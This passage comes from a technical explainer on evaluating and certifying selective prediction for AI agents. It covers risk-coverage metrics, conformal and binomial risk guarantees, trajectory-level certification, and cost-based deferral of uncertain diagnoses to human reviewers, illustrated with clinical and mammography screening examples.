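More checking seems to have made one result worse. For the 30B agent on pancreatitis, extra checks on every case gave a higher AUROC than checks on uncertain cases alone, but also a higher risk. The published rates fit whole numbers of errors, which makes the size of the difference easier to judge:

| Disease (30B agent) | Cases with extra checks | AUROC | Risk@0.5 | Errors in the accepted half |
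|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | None | 0.979 | 0.074 | 12 of 162 |
| Diverticulitis | Uncertain | 0.986 | 0.037 | 6 of 162 |
| Diverticulitis | All | 0.998 | 0.031 | 5 of 162 |
| Cholecystitis | None | 0.956 | 0.051 | 20 of 396 |
| Cholecystitis | Uncertain | 0.958 | 0.048 | 19 of 396 |
| Cholecystitis | All | 0.965 | 0.038 | 15 of 396 |
| Pancreatitis | None | 0.890 | 0.300 | 103 of 343 |
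| Pancreatitis | Uncertain | 0.906 | 0.283 | 97 of 343 |
| Pancreatitis | All | 0.912 | 0.292 | 100 of 343 |

AUROC and risk can diverge like this because AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one, while Risk@0.5 depends only on which cases are above the cutoff. In the ten-case example, moving the confident error from third place to fifth raises AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88, but the risk at 50% coverage stays at 20%.

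On pancreatitis, though, the difference may be due to chance, because it is only three trajectories. The 95% interval is 24% to 33% for 97 errors out of 343, and 25% to 34% for 100 errors. On diverticulitis, the interval is 1.7% to 7.8% for 6 errors out of 162, and 1.3% to 7.0% for 5 errors.

Both versions ranked the same trajectories and probably accepted mostly the same ones, so overlapping intervals don't settle whether the versions differ. A paired comparison looks only at the trajectories that entered or left the accepted half. On pancreatitis, the evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the three extra errors came from three wrong trajectories entering and none leaving. Even then, three changes in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time if entering and leaving were equally likely. The data therefore don't show that checking every case harms the accepted half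 on pancreatitis, or that it helps on diverticulitis, where the two versions differ by one error.

Errors on diverticulitis fell from 12 to 6 when uncertain cases were checked. This drop is better supported but still borderline. If six wrong trajectories left the accepted half and none entered, chance would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. If seven left and one entered, the probability would be about 7%.

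Even these calculations overstate the precision, because a hard-to-diagnose patient can contribute errors from several trajectories. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating intervals and finds that ignoring this kind of grouping biases the estimates. With $m$ trajectories per patient and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the variance is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If the accepted half contained four trajectories per patient and the correlation were 0.5, the interval for pancreatitis would widen from 24–33% to about 21–36%.

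The paper also gives different figures for the same result. In the text, the 30B agent's risk on diverticulitis is 0.0802 without extra checks and 0.0494 with them, which fits 13 and 8 errors rather than the 12 and 6 in the table. The pooled risk of the 30B agent with three guidelines is 0.127 in two tables and 0.130 in two others, a difference of three errors. These discrepancies matter little for the comparison with weaker verifiers such as self-consistency, which had a risk of 0.167 on diverticulitis and 0.373 on pancreatitis. But they are as large as the differences between checking some cases and checking all of them.

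### Averaging over the whole curve

Risk at one coverage reflects only one threshold, so researchers who compare verifiers often average risk over all thresholds. The usual measure is AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. For the ten cases, it is the average of the risks after accepting the top case, the top two, and so on up to all ten. This gives an AURC of 0.22, and lower values are better.

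AURC penalises confident errors very heavily. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that it equals an ordinary error rate in which each error has the weight

$$-\ln(1 - G),$$

where $G$ is the share of cases with no higher confidence. The weights average 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. Of the four errors in the example, the one in third place accounts for 64% of the AURC. If it had been in first place, the AURC would have risen from 0.22 to 0.37. Zhou and colleagues also show that the usual estimate of AURC is biased in small samples, though it approaches the true value as the number of cases grows.

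Base accuracy limits AURC too. Averaging the floor over all coverages gives the best possible value,

$$\text{AURC}^* = (1 - A) + A\ln A.$$

Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *GroundControl*, tested their uncertainty score on agents that follow instructions to find an object in simulated rooms. On four sets of tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 53% to 58% of the time, and the score's AURC was between 0.10 and 0.13. On a fifth set with longer routes, GPT-4o succeeded 16.7% of the time, and the AURC was 0.55. By the formula, the lowest possible AURC at that success rate is 0.53, so the score ranked the runs almost perfectly despite its high AURC.

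Subtracting the minimum gives the excess AURC, which averaged only 0.0024 in that experiment. This low value is less impressive because the uncertainty score uses the agent's final distance from the target, and a run counted as successful if that distance was within a metre. A verifier for medical diagnoses can't measure how far a diagnosis is from the correct one.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to averaging selective risk at all. Selective risk describes cases that the system has already accepted. Someone who is assessing the whole system should ask how likely a new case is to be both wrong and accepted. They call this the generalised risk:

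$$\text{generalised risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-Z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau].$$

In the ten cases it is 10% at thresholds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and 20% at 0.5. A stricter threshold can never raise it, because deferring a case can't add an accepted error. The area under its curve, AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and base accuracy:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,A(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-A)^2.$$

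If the ranking is perfect, only the second term remains. For the ten cases, AUGRC is 0.13, and it would rise only to 0.15 if the confident error moved from third place to first.

Which verifier is better can depend on which of the two areas is used. Suppose two verifiers rank the same ten answers, four of which are wrong. One puts a wrong answer at the top and ranks the rest well, while the other puts two wrong answers just above the middle.

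| Ranks of the wrong answers | AUROC | Risk at 30% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 9, 10 | 0.75 | 33% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 4, 5, 8, 10 | 0.71 | 0% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The second verifier has the better AURC despite its lower AUROC. Traub and colleagues consider this a flaw, since a better ranking with the same accuracy should never get a worse score. In their tests of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them.

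They also found a case where the method with both lower accuracy and poorer ranking had the better AURC. This was due to a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. The same could happen with agents. If a hospital record names the wrong disease, an agent's correct and confident diagnosis would be counted as an error at the top of the ranking.

Still, a hospital that plans to accept only 30% of its cases should choose the second verifier, which has the better AURC, and one that plans to accept half should choose the first. An average over all coverages includes many that the hospital would never use. Such an average is useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen an operating point, and AUGRC seems better for this because it can be calculated directly from accuracy and AUROC. For GLEAN with three guidelines and the 30B agent, the pooled AUROC of 0.939 and accuracy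 of 50% give an AUGRC of 0.14. The minimum at that accuracy is 0.125, and random scores would give 0.25.

### What a ranking leaves out

AUROC, AURC, AUGRC and Risk@0.5 depend only on the order of the cases, so they can miss changes in calibration. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey recalibrated the confidence that an agent stated during runs on τ²-bench. AUROC changed by about 0.3 standard errors, while their score for the whole sequence of forecasts changed by about 43 standard errors.

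In the full version of the study, the agent, built on Gemma 4 31B, nearly always stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Raghu and colleagues scored each step by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. By this measure, the agent's forecasts were 5.66 units worse than always stating the average success rate, and after recalibration they were 0.008 units better. The 5.66 figure is large partly because the logarithmic penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast nears certainty. The 0.008 figure means that the recalibrated confidence gave a user almost no information beyond the average success rate.

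Inflated confidence does no harm if the hospital accepts a fixed share of cases or picks its threshold using its own labelled cases. It does harm if someone reads 0.95 as a 5% chance of error, uses that figure to weigh the cost of a review, or sets the threshold at 0.9 because that sounds safe. Measuring risk at a fixed threshold of 0.9 would have exposed the problem on τ²-bench, because that threshold would have accepted nearly every case.

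Trajectory ECE, the calibration error that Zhang, Choubey and colleagues calculate from one confidence score per run, would detect the inflated confidence. But like any ECE, it can be zero for a verifier that gives every run the same probability, so it can't replace a measure of ranking.

These measures also need an outcome for every run, but many runs never produce one. Of 500 runs on WebShop, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 because the agent's output was malformed. Another 145 reached the step limit, and only 163 ended with an outcome. Runs that reached the limit were three times as long as completed ones, which suggests their tasks were harder, yet the average stated confidence was almost the same in both groups.

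Leaving out unfinished runs overstates coverage. If a verifier accepted half of the 163 completed runs, its coverage would be 50% of completed runs, 27% of runs with well-formed output and 16% of all runs. Unfinished runs should count as deferred, because a person has to take over those tasks.

For agents that act on the world, even a correct risk–coverage curve is an incomplete measure. Lin and colleagues point out that AURC ignores the consequences of stopping partway through a run, when the agent may have done half of the work or taken a step that nobody can undo. This omission matters less for a diagnosis agent that works from recorded data and defers only after it has answered.

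### What to report

A risk figure is most useful as a count. The hospital in the first section accepted 120 of 200 diagnoses and found 6 of those 120 wrong, so the risk is 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 10.5%. From the count, readers can see that two more errors would have raised the risk to 6.7%. If some patients appear more than once, the report should also give the number of patients and an interval calculated by patient.

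A report should give the agent's base accuracy for each disease alongside the risk, because accuracy limits how low the risk can be at a given coverage. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a risk of 28% is due to the verifier ranking badly or the agent rarely finding the right diagnosis. The report should also state whether it fixed the confidence or the coverage. If it fixed the confidence, it should say which cases were used for calibration. If it fixed the coverage, it should give the corresponding confidence threshold, since a clinic that sees one patient at a time can't rank a batch and needs a threshold to apply.

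Reporting one operating point is rarely enough, because another hospital may be able to review more or fewer cases. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026), a paper on training models with imperfect verifiers, lists every threshold its researchers declared in advance, with separate intervals for risk and coverage. One of its settings had a risk of only 1.1% but accepted too few cases to meet the coverage requirement in any of the repeated runs. A table that showed only risk would have made that setting look like the best. The paper allows the area under the risk-coverage curve as a summary only in addition to the table, and only over a stated range of coverages that all the methods reach.

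## Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

The hospital that found 6 errors among 120 accepted diagnoses can't assume that the next 120 will go as well. If a threshold's true risk is 10%, a sample of 30 accepted cases has an 18% chance of containing at most one error. Choosing the threshold on the same sample makes it more likely that the hospital will underestimate the risk. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one with an acceptable error rate, it will tend to pick one that, by chance, made fewer errors in the sample than its true risk would predict.

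### An upper bound for every threshold

The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial calculation, allows for luck. Suppose a threshold accepts $n$ labelled cases, of which $k$ are wrong. The bound $u$ is the risk at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

For 6 errors in 120 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, $u$ is 9.6%. If the hospital tries $m$ thresholds, it can compute each bound with $\delta/m$ instead of $\delta$, so that the chance that any of the bounds is too low is at most $\delta$. With 101 thresholds, the bound for the same 6 errors rises to 15.0%.

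The full procedure is:

1. Fix the agent, the verifier, the list of thresholds, the risk limit and $\delta$ before looking at the labels.
2. Score a set of labelled trajectories.
3. At each threshold, count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and compute the upper bound with $\delta/m$.
4. Keep the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none passes, defer every case.

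With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of drawing a labelled sample that leads to a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit is at most 5%. The labelled trajectories used to choose the threshold should be different from those used to fit the calibrator, unless the calibrator preserves the order of the scores. GLEAN's calibrator combines two totals, so fitting it can change the order.

Even without a single error, a threshold needs enough accepted cases to pass. The formula for E-valuator's minimum number of correct runs also gives this minimum, with the risk limit in place of $\alpha$ and $\delta/m$ in place of $\delta$:

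| Risk limit | One preset threshold | 101 thresholds sharing the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 758 |

The 299 cases must all be accepted ones, so a threshold with 40% coverage requires about 750 labelled trajectories. If one of the accepted cases is an error, the requirement rises from 299 to 473 accepted cases. A system with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 accepted cases.

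Testing fewer thresholds makes the correction smaller. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a binary search, which tests only 10 thresholds for 1,000 labelled cases. Certifying 1% risk then requires 528 error-free accepted cases instead of 758.

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes fixed-sequence testing, which can avoid the correction. The procedure tests the thresholds in an order set in advance, each with the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. It can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with a probability of at most $\delta$. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) goes from the strictest threshold to the most permissive. If the first threshold accepts fewer than 29 cases, it can't pass a 10% limit, and the search ends immediately.

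### Certified thresholds for stated confidence

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied the corrected bound to 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models stated their confidence in answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Each of the 22 combinations of model and task had 200 labelled questions for choosing a threshold. With a 20% risk limit, three combinations passed:

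| Model and task | Coverage | Selective risk on test questions | Risk of accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

The two ARC-Challenge results mostly reflect accurate models. Only on TruthfulQA did the confidence scores remove a large share of the errors.

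No combination passed at the 10% risk limit. The larger Qwen model's risk on ARC-Challenge was below 10% even when it answered every question, but the sample was too small to show this. With 200 accepted cases and 20 thresholds, about the average number in this study, a threshold passes only if at most 8 answers are wrong, but a risk of 8.2% produces about 16 errors. An even chance of passing would require roughly 2,000 labelled questions. A model whose risk is below the limit can therefore fail certification because there are too few labels.

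The certificates also apply only to the task that supplied the labels. When Shen used thresholds from ARC-Challenge on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. All the questions were multiple choice, so the study doesn't show how the method would work for agents with long trajectories.

Better training can raise certified coverage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning that rewards calibration doesn't easily fix this, because the model rarely tries low values and so gets little feedback on them. The paper's method, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence range. The target confidence for each example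 is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the correctness of that response (1 if correct, 0 if not).

Half of the questions were used to certify thresholds from 101 candidates, and the other half to measure coverage. On mathematics with a 10% risk limit, CalibSFT raised certified coverage from 31.4% to 62.6% for one reinforcement learning method. For four others, coverage started between 0% and 28.8% and rose to between 33.3% and 66.1%. A perfect ranking would have allowed 82.0% coverage. For some methods, coverage depended heavily on which questions had labels, with a standard deviation of up to 21 percentage points across ten random splits.

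Tied scores probably explain the zeros. If most answers share a few high confidence values, a threshold must accept or reject each large group as a whole, and no threshold can pass if even the top group contains too many errors.

On general reasoning questions unlike those in training, certified coverage at a 20% limit rose from zero to between 16.8% and 22.8%. Wang, Luo and colleagues chose these thresholds using labelled questions of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that a certificate holds on a new task.

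### Three error rates that a guarantee can limit

A "5% error guarantee" can refer to any of three rates:

| Rate | Errors counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | Wrong answers that the system accepts | All accepted answers |
| Generalised risk | Wrong answers that the system accepts | All cases |
| False alarm rate | Correct answers that the system flags | All correct answers |

Selective risk is the generalised risk divided by coverage. If accepted errors make up 2% of all cases and coverage is 20%, then 10% of the accepted answers are wrong.

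Converting from a false alarm rate $f$, which is what E-valuator limits, also requires the base accuracy $A$ and the share $d$ of wrong answers that the monitor flags:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{(1-A)(1-d)}{(1-A)(1-d) + A(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 60% of answers are correct, the false alarm rate is 5%, and the monitor catches half of the errors. Out of 100 answers, it lets through 57 correct and 20 wrong ones. The selective risk is $20/77$, or 26%, even though the false alarm guarantee holds.

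Generalised risk is the easiest to control, using the method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). With $n$ labelled cases and a limit $\alpha$, one picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{accepted errors}}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 199 labelled cases and a limit of 2%, that threshold accepts at most three wrong answers. The added 1 allows for the next case being another wrong answer that is accepted. Trying many thresholds requires no correction, because loosening the threshold never reduces the number of wrong answers accepted. The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could equally well have been any of the labelled ones. It limits the average risk over possible labelled samples, so the risk at a threshold chosen from one particular sample may exceed the limit.

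The same shortcut doesn't work for selective risk, which can go up or down as the threshold becomes more permissive. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the excess over the limit stays small if removing any one labelled case would barely move the threshold. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an example with independent cases in which the most permissive threshold that looked safe exceeded the limit on average. They work with the inequality

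$$E[(\text{error} - \alpha)\cdot\text{accepted}] \le 0,$$

where both variables are 0 or 1. Each accepted correct answer lowers the total by $\alpha$, and each accepted error raises it by $1-\alpha$. If the left side is as high as 0.01 instead of zero, selective risk exceeds the limit by 0.01 divided by coverage, which is 5 percentage points at 20% coverage.

The remedy starts from a threshold known to be safe by some margin and loosens it to accept a limited number of additional cases. Suppose the risk limit is 10% and the safe threshold accepts 40% of cases with a 5% risk. With 1,000 labelled cases, the tighter method's candidate thresholds accept at most 20 more of them, which adds only about 2 percentage points of coverage.

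### Guarantees for whole trajectories

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies conformal risk control to complete agent runs. Each step gets a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, based on signals such as retrieval confidence or tool errors. The score for the run is $1 - \prod_j (1-S_j)$, the product rule applied to risks, and the system accepts the run if this score is low enough. A labelled run counts as a failure if an audit finds a failure at any step.

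They argue that a score based only on the final answer can miss failures in earlier steps. Suppose a system accepts 50 of 100 runs. Two of these end in a wrong answer, and six others end in an acceptable answer that rests on the wrong document. Accepted runs with a wrong answer make up 2% of all runs, but counting both kinds of failure raises the figure to 8%. A threshold that limits wrong answers puts no limit on the other six failures, because the final-answer score may not respond to them.

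This argument depends on counting a correct answer with a bad step as a failure. For a hospital that only wants to limit wrong diagnoses, the six runs aren't errors. The stricter definition makes sense if some steps matter in themselves, such as checking for allergies before ordering a scan with contrast dye.

To handle drift, ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones and becomes stricter when few do. Opoku and Banahene tested it on runs in which retrieval and tool use became harder partway through. The target was to keep accepted failures at or below 8% of all runs:

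| Test, after the shift | Final-answer score | Trajectory score, fixed calibration | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Retrieval of public text passages | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Live retrieval and tool use | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Most of the improvement in the first two tests came from scoring the whole trajectory. The adjustment for drift made a large difference only in the live test, where ToolChain-CRC accepted 13.6% of runs. Accepted failures were 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed. A hospital that read the 8% target as a limit on selective risk, the failure rate among accepted runs, would greatly underestimate how often those runs fail.

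The live test was extreme because retrieval failed in 91.4% of the shifted runs, leaving at most 8.6% free of failures. The figures imply that ToolChain-CRC accepted nearly all of those failure-free runs. It therefore ranked runs well, but a limit on generalised risk also allowed it to accept many failures.

The theory guarantees much less under drift than these results suggest. Its limit on risk is the target plus a margin, which depends on how far the current runs have moved from the labelled ones and how quickly risk changes with that distance. In a separate test on simulated runs, the estimated margin was 67.5 percentage points, which raised the limit from 8% to about 75%.

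### Guarantees built from steps

Some methods produce a prediction set at each step, which is a list of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If that probability is 90% at each of three steps and the errors are independent, all three sets contain the correct option 72.9% of the time. Without independence, the chance of at least one miss can be as high as the sum of the three error rates, 30%. Dividing the total allowed error rate equally among the steps (a Bonferroni correction) gives a valid guarantee for all three together, but it makes the sets larger, so a person has to choose more often.

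*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a robot-planning method that avoids this division by calibrating on the weakest step of each plan. A language model proposes several next actions and assigns a probability to each. For every labelled plan, KnowNo records the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. With 99 plans and a 90% target, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest of these values. At each step of a new plan, the robot keeps the actions at or above the cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

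If the lowest-scoring correct action in a plan is above the cutoff, all the other correct actions are too, so a single cutoff covers the whole plan no matter how strongly the steps depend on each other. The guarantee assumes the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were available to the model. With a 75% target, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials but needed help in 92% of them. When it never asked for help, it completed 38%. The target applies to the robot and the person together, so we can infer little from it about how reliable the robot is alone.

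*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the same idea to text-processing pipelines. On a three-stage pipeline with a 90% target, calibrating each stage separately covered all stages in 86.5% of cases, a Bonferroni correction in 93.4%, and calibrating on the worst stage in 96.4%. But the worst-stage method fell short of an 80% target, reaching 76.6%. With 500 test sentences, this shortfall could be due to chance, or the test sentences may have differed from the labelled ones.

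Calibrating on the weakest step requires scores from every stage on the same cases. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, considers systems whose stages were calibrated separately, such as one that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. If both stages can still be checked on the same cases, the simplest approach is to count the cases in which either stage fails and compute one binomial bound from that count. With enough cases, this bound was 13.7% lower than the Bonferroni limit, but with a small sample it was higher. Combining separate bounds for each stage with a bound on how often they fail together gave a result only 0.6% lower than the Bonferroni limit.

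If a hospital has cases labelled with the correct diagnosis, it can apply the binomial bound directly to the agent's final answers. Guarantees about individual steps are more useful when the agent has to ask for help before it acts.

### What voids a guarantee

A guarantee applies to the system and the mix of cases that produced the labels. A new model version, prompt or search tool can change both the answers and their scores. GLEAN's extra checks also change the scores, so the labelled cases must go through the same checks.

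A change in the mix of cases can raise the overall risk above the guaranteed limit, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a threshold has a 2% risk on diverticulitis and 25% on pancreatitis. If pancreatitis makes up 10% of the accepted cases, the overall risk is 4.3%, but at 40% it is 11.2%. Separate certificates for each disease would avoid this problem, though each would need its own labelled cases.

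Li tested a more severe change by using classifiers calibrated on one network dataset to label traffic from another. The prediction sets missed the correct label every time, even where the classifier's top choice was right 78% of the time. At least 96% of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing the correct labels.

Flawed test questions can also make a certificate misleading. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option always came first. A model that always picked the first option would have been right every time and could have received a certificate that gave no assurance about other questions. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

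Counting repeated runs of one case as independent makes the sample look larger than it is. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that decide automatically whether agent runs succeeded. In one dataset of 512 runs on 32 web tasks, outcomes on the same task had a correlation of 0.80, so the runs carried about as much information as 39 independent ones. A binomial bound that ignored this correlation certified automatic decisions on 98% of runs with a 20% error limit. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of resamples, although the guarantee allowed at most 5%. This evidence comes from one dataset, and the same bound met its guarantee in their simulations.

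The simplest remedy is to use one run per patient or task, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did with their labelled questions. But this left too little data to certify anything on the seven datasets that Gan and colleagues examined. They instead repeatedly draw whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculate the error rate each time, and require a high percentile of those rates to be within the limit. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials.

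If a threshold has no observed errors, every resample is also error-free, so the resampling method passes the threshold at any risk limit, however few tasks there are. A hospital could guard against this by also requiring the minimum number of accepted cases that an error-free sample needs to support the risk limit, counting each patient once.

Gan and colleagues also give separate guarantees against wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. Most of their guarantees cover automatically rejecting failed runs. They could rarely give one for accepting runs as successful, which is the decision a hospital needs.

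When conditions keep changing, a single certificate soon becomes outdated. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) continually tests each threshold with its own e-process as new outcomes arrive, and does not act if none passes. The tests don't require exchangeable cases, but a threshold that has passed remains safe only if the risk doesn't drift too far before the next reset.

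## Deferring uncertain cases to people

A low selective risk doesn't ensure that few patients get a wrong diagnosis, because clinicians also make mistakes on the cases they review. If $C$ is the coverage, $R$ the selective risk and $h$ the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, the total error rate is

$$C R + (1-C)\,h.$$

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and the hospital compares two thresholds:

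| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted runs | 700 | 500 |
| Errors among them | 28 (4%) | 10 (2%) |
| Reviewed runs | 300 | 500 |
| Reviewers' errors | 30 (10%) | 40 (8%) |
| Total errors | 58 | 50 |

The stricter threshold halves the selective risk but lowers total errors by only 14%. The hospital needs 200 more reviews to prevent 8 errors, or 25 per error prevented.

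The difference comes entirely from the 200 runs that move from the agent to the reviewers. The agent was wrong on 18 of them (9%). Assuming the reviewers handled the first 300 runs as before, they were wrong on 10 (5%). If they had been wrong on 10% of the additional runs, the total would have been 60 errors, two more than with the looser threshold, despite the stricter threshold's lower selective risk.

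A hospital therefore has to measure its reviewers' error rate on the cases it defers. Their average error rate over all patients probably underestimates this, since cases that are hard for an agent are often hard for people too. The review queue model in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) and KnowNo's guarantee both assume that the experts are always right, so neither accounts for reviewers' mistakes.

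### The threshold with the lowest cost

Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of a review. For an answer with a calibrated probability $p$ of being correct, accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Deferring costs $c + hL$, since the hospital pays for the review and the reviewer may still be wrong. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p > 1 - h - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With a human error rate of 5%, a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100, the threshold is 0.90.

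This is a version of Chow's rule, which comes from work on optical character recognition. As Lin and colleagues state it, if an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a fixed loss of $\lambda$, a classifier should answer when its probability of being right is at least $1-\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is $h + c/L$.

At these costs, the looser threshold in the example is better. Its 58 errors and 300 reviews cost 7,300, while the stricter threshold's 50 errors and 500 reviews cost 7,500. The agent was right on 91% of the 200 runs that only the stricter threshold sends to review, just above the cutoff of 0.90.

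The threshold falls to 0.80 if reviewers are wrong 15% of the time, and rises to 0.925 if an error costs 200 instead of 100. A hospital may therefore want a different threshold for each disease. If it also has a certified threshold, it can use the stricter of the two.

### When review capacity is fixed

Many institutions can't buy more reviews at a constant price. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this problem in breast screening. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and some cases also need a consensus conference. Screening programmes don't have enough radiologists, and each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer.

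When review capacity is fixed, the coverage and the threshold both depend on the caseload. A hospital that can review 30 cases a day must accept 70% of answers when 100 patients arrive and 80% when 150 arrive. Suppose the threshold has to fall from 0.90 to 0.80 on the busy day. With the same human error rate and error cost as before, a threshold of 0.80 would minimize the total cost if a review cost 15, so the shortage of reviewers has the same effect as tripling the price of a review. On a quiet day with 60 patients, perhaps only 18 cases fall below 0.90, and the hospital has no reason to review 12 more just because it has the capacity.

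Because patients arrive one at a time, the hospital can also take the current queue into account. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* models the decision as depending on both the confidence in the answer and the number of cases already waiting, with no deferral possible once the queue is full. A borderline case that is worth reviewing when the queue is empty may have to be passed over when only one place is left, because that place could go to a more doubtful case.

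Data from Norway's breast screening programme make it possible to estimate total error at a fixed coverage. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* scored past examinations that two radiologists had each read independently. Suppose the programme had accepted the 70% with the lowest scores as negative and radiologists had read the rest as they did before:

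| | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Accepted as negative: cancers that radiologists had found | 107 |
| Accepted as negative: interval cancers | 625 |
| Read by radiologists: interval cancers | 1,187 |
| Total | 1,919 |

Interval cancers are those found between screenings, after a negative result. The selective risk would have been only 0.1%, mainly because cancer is rare in screening. The system would have missed a total of 1,919 cancers, 107 more than the 1,812 missed when radiologists read every examination, but radiologists would have had about 712,000 fewer examinations to read. This estimate leaves out false alarms, and radiologists might read differently if they knew the AI had already removed the low-risk cases.

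Thresholds set on past data may need adjusting for new cases, as a deployment in Britain's National Health Service showed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, where the data differed enough from the old data that the threshold needed recalibrating. Such a shift can change both how many cases go to reviewers and the risk among the rest. The AI didn't affect care during the deployment, so the study couldn't show whether sending uncertain cases to radiologists improved outcomes.

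### Deferring where the person does better

Chow's rule with a single human error rate treats all reviews as equally useful. Suppose the agent has a confidence of 0.80 in each of two diagnoses. A clinician would be wrong on 5% of cases like the first and 30% of cases like the second. With the same costs as before, accepting either answer has an expected cost of 20. Deferring has an expected cost of 10 for the first case and 35 for the second, so the hospital should defer only the first.

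Learning to defer builds this comparison into training. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to case $x$, $m(x)$ the expert's answer and $y$ the truth. The deferral rule $D(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the average of

$$(1-D(x))\,\ell(f(x),y) + D(x)\,\bigl(\ell(m(x),y) + c\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss from an answer and $c$ the cost of asking. If the model and the deferral rule learn together, the model can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. A hospital with a fixed agent can train only the deferral rule.

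A deferral rule is hard to train directly because each decision is either to defer or not, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute for the true loss. According to Lin and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag found that common substitutes based on confidence may fail to find the best rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag's method avoids this by treating "defer" as an additional class that the model can predict.

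The training data must include the expert's answers as well as the correct ones. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers a system that chooses among several experts with different fees and receives an expert's answer only after paying for it. Similarly, a hospital whose reviewers see only deferred cases never learns how well they would do on the cases it accepts without review, so it should also send them a random sample of those.

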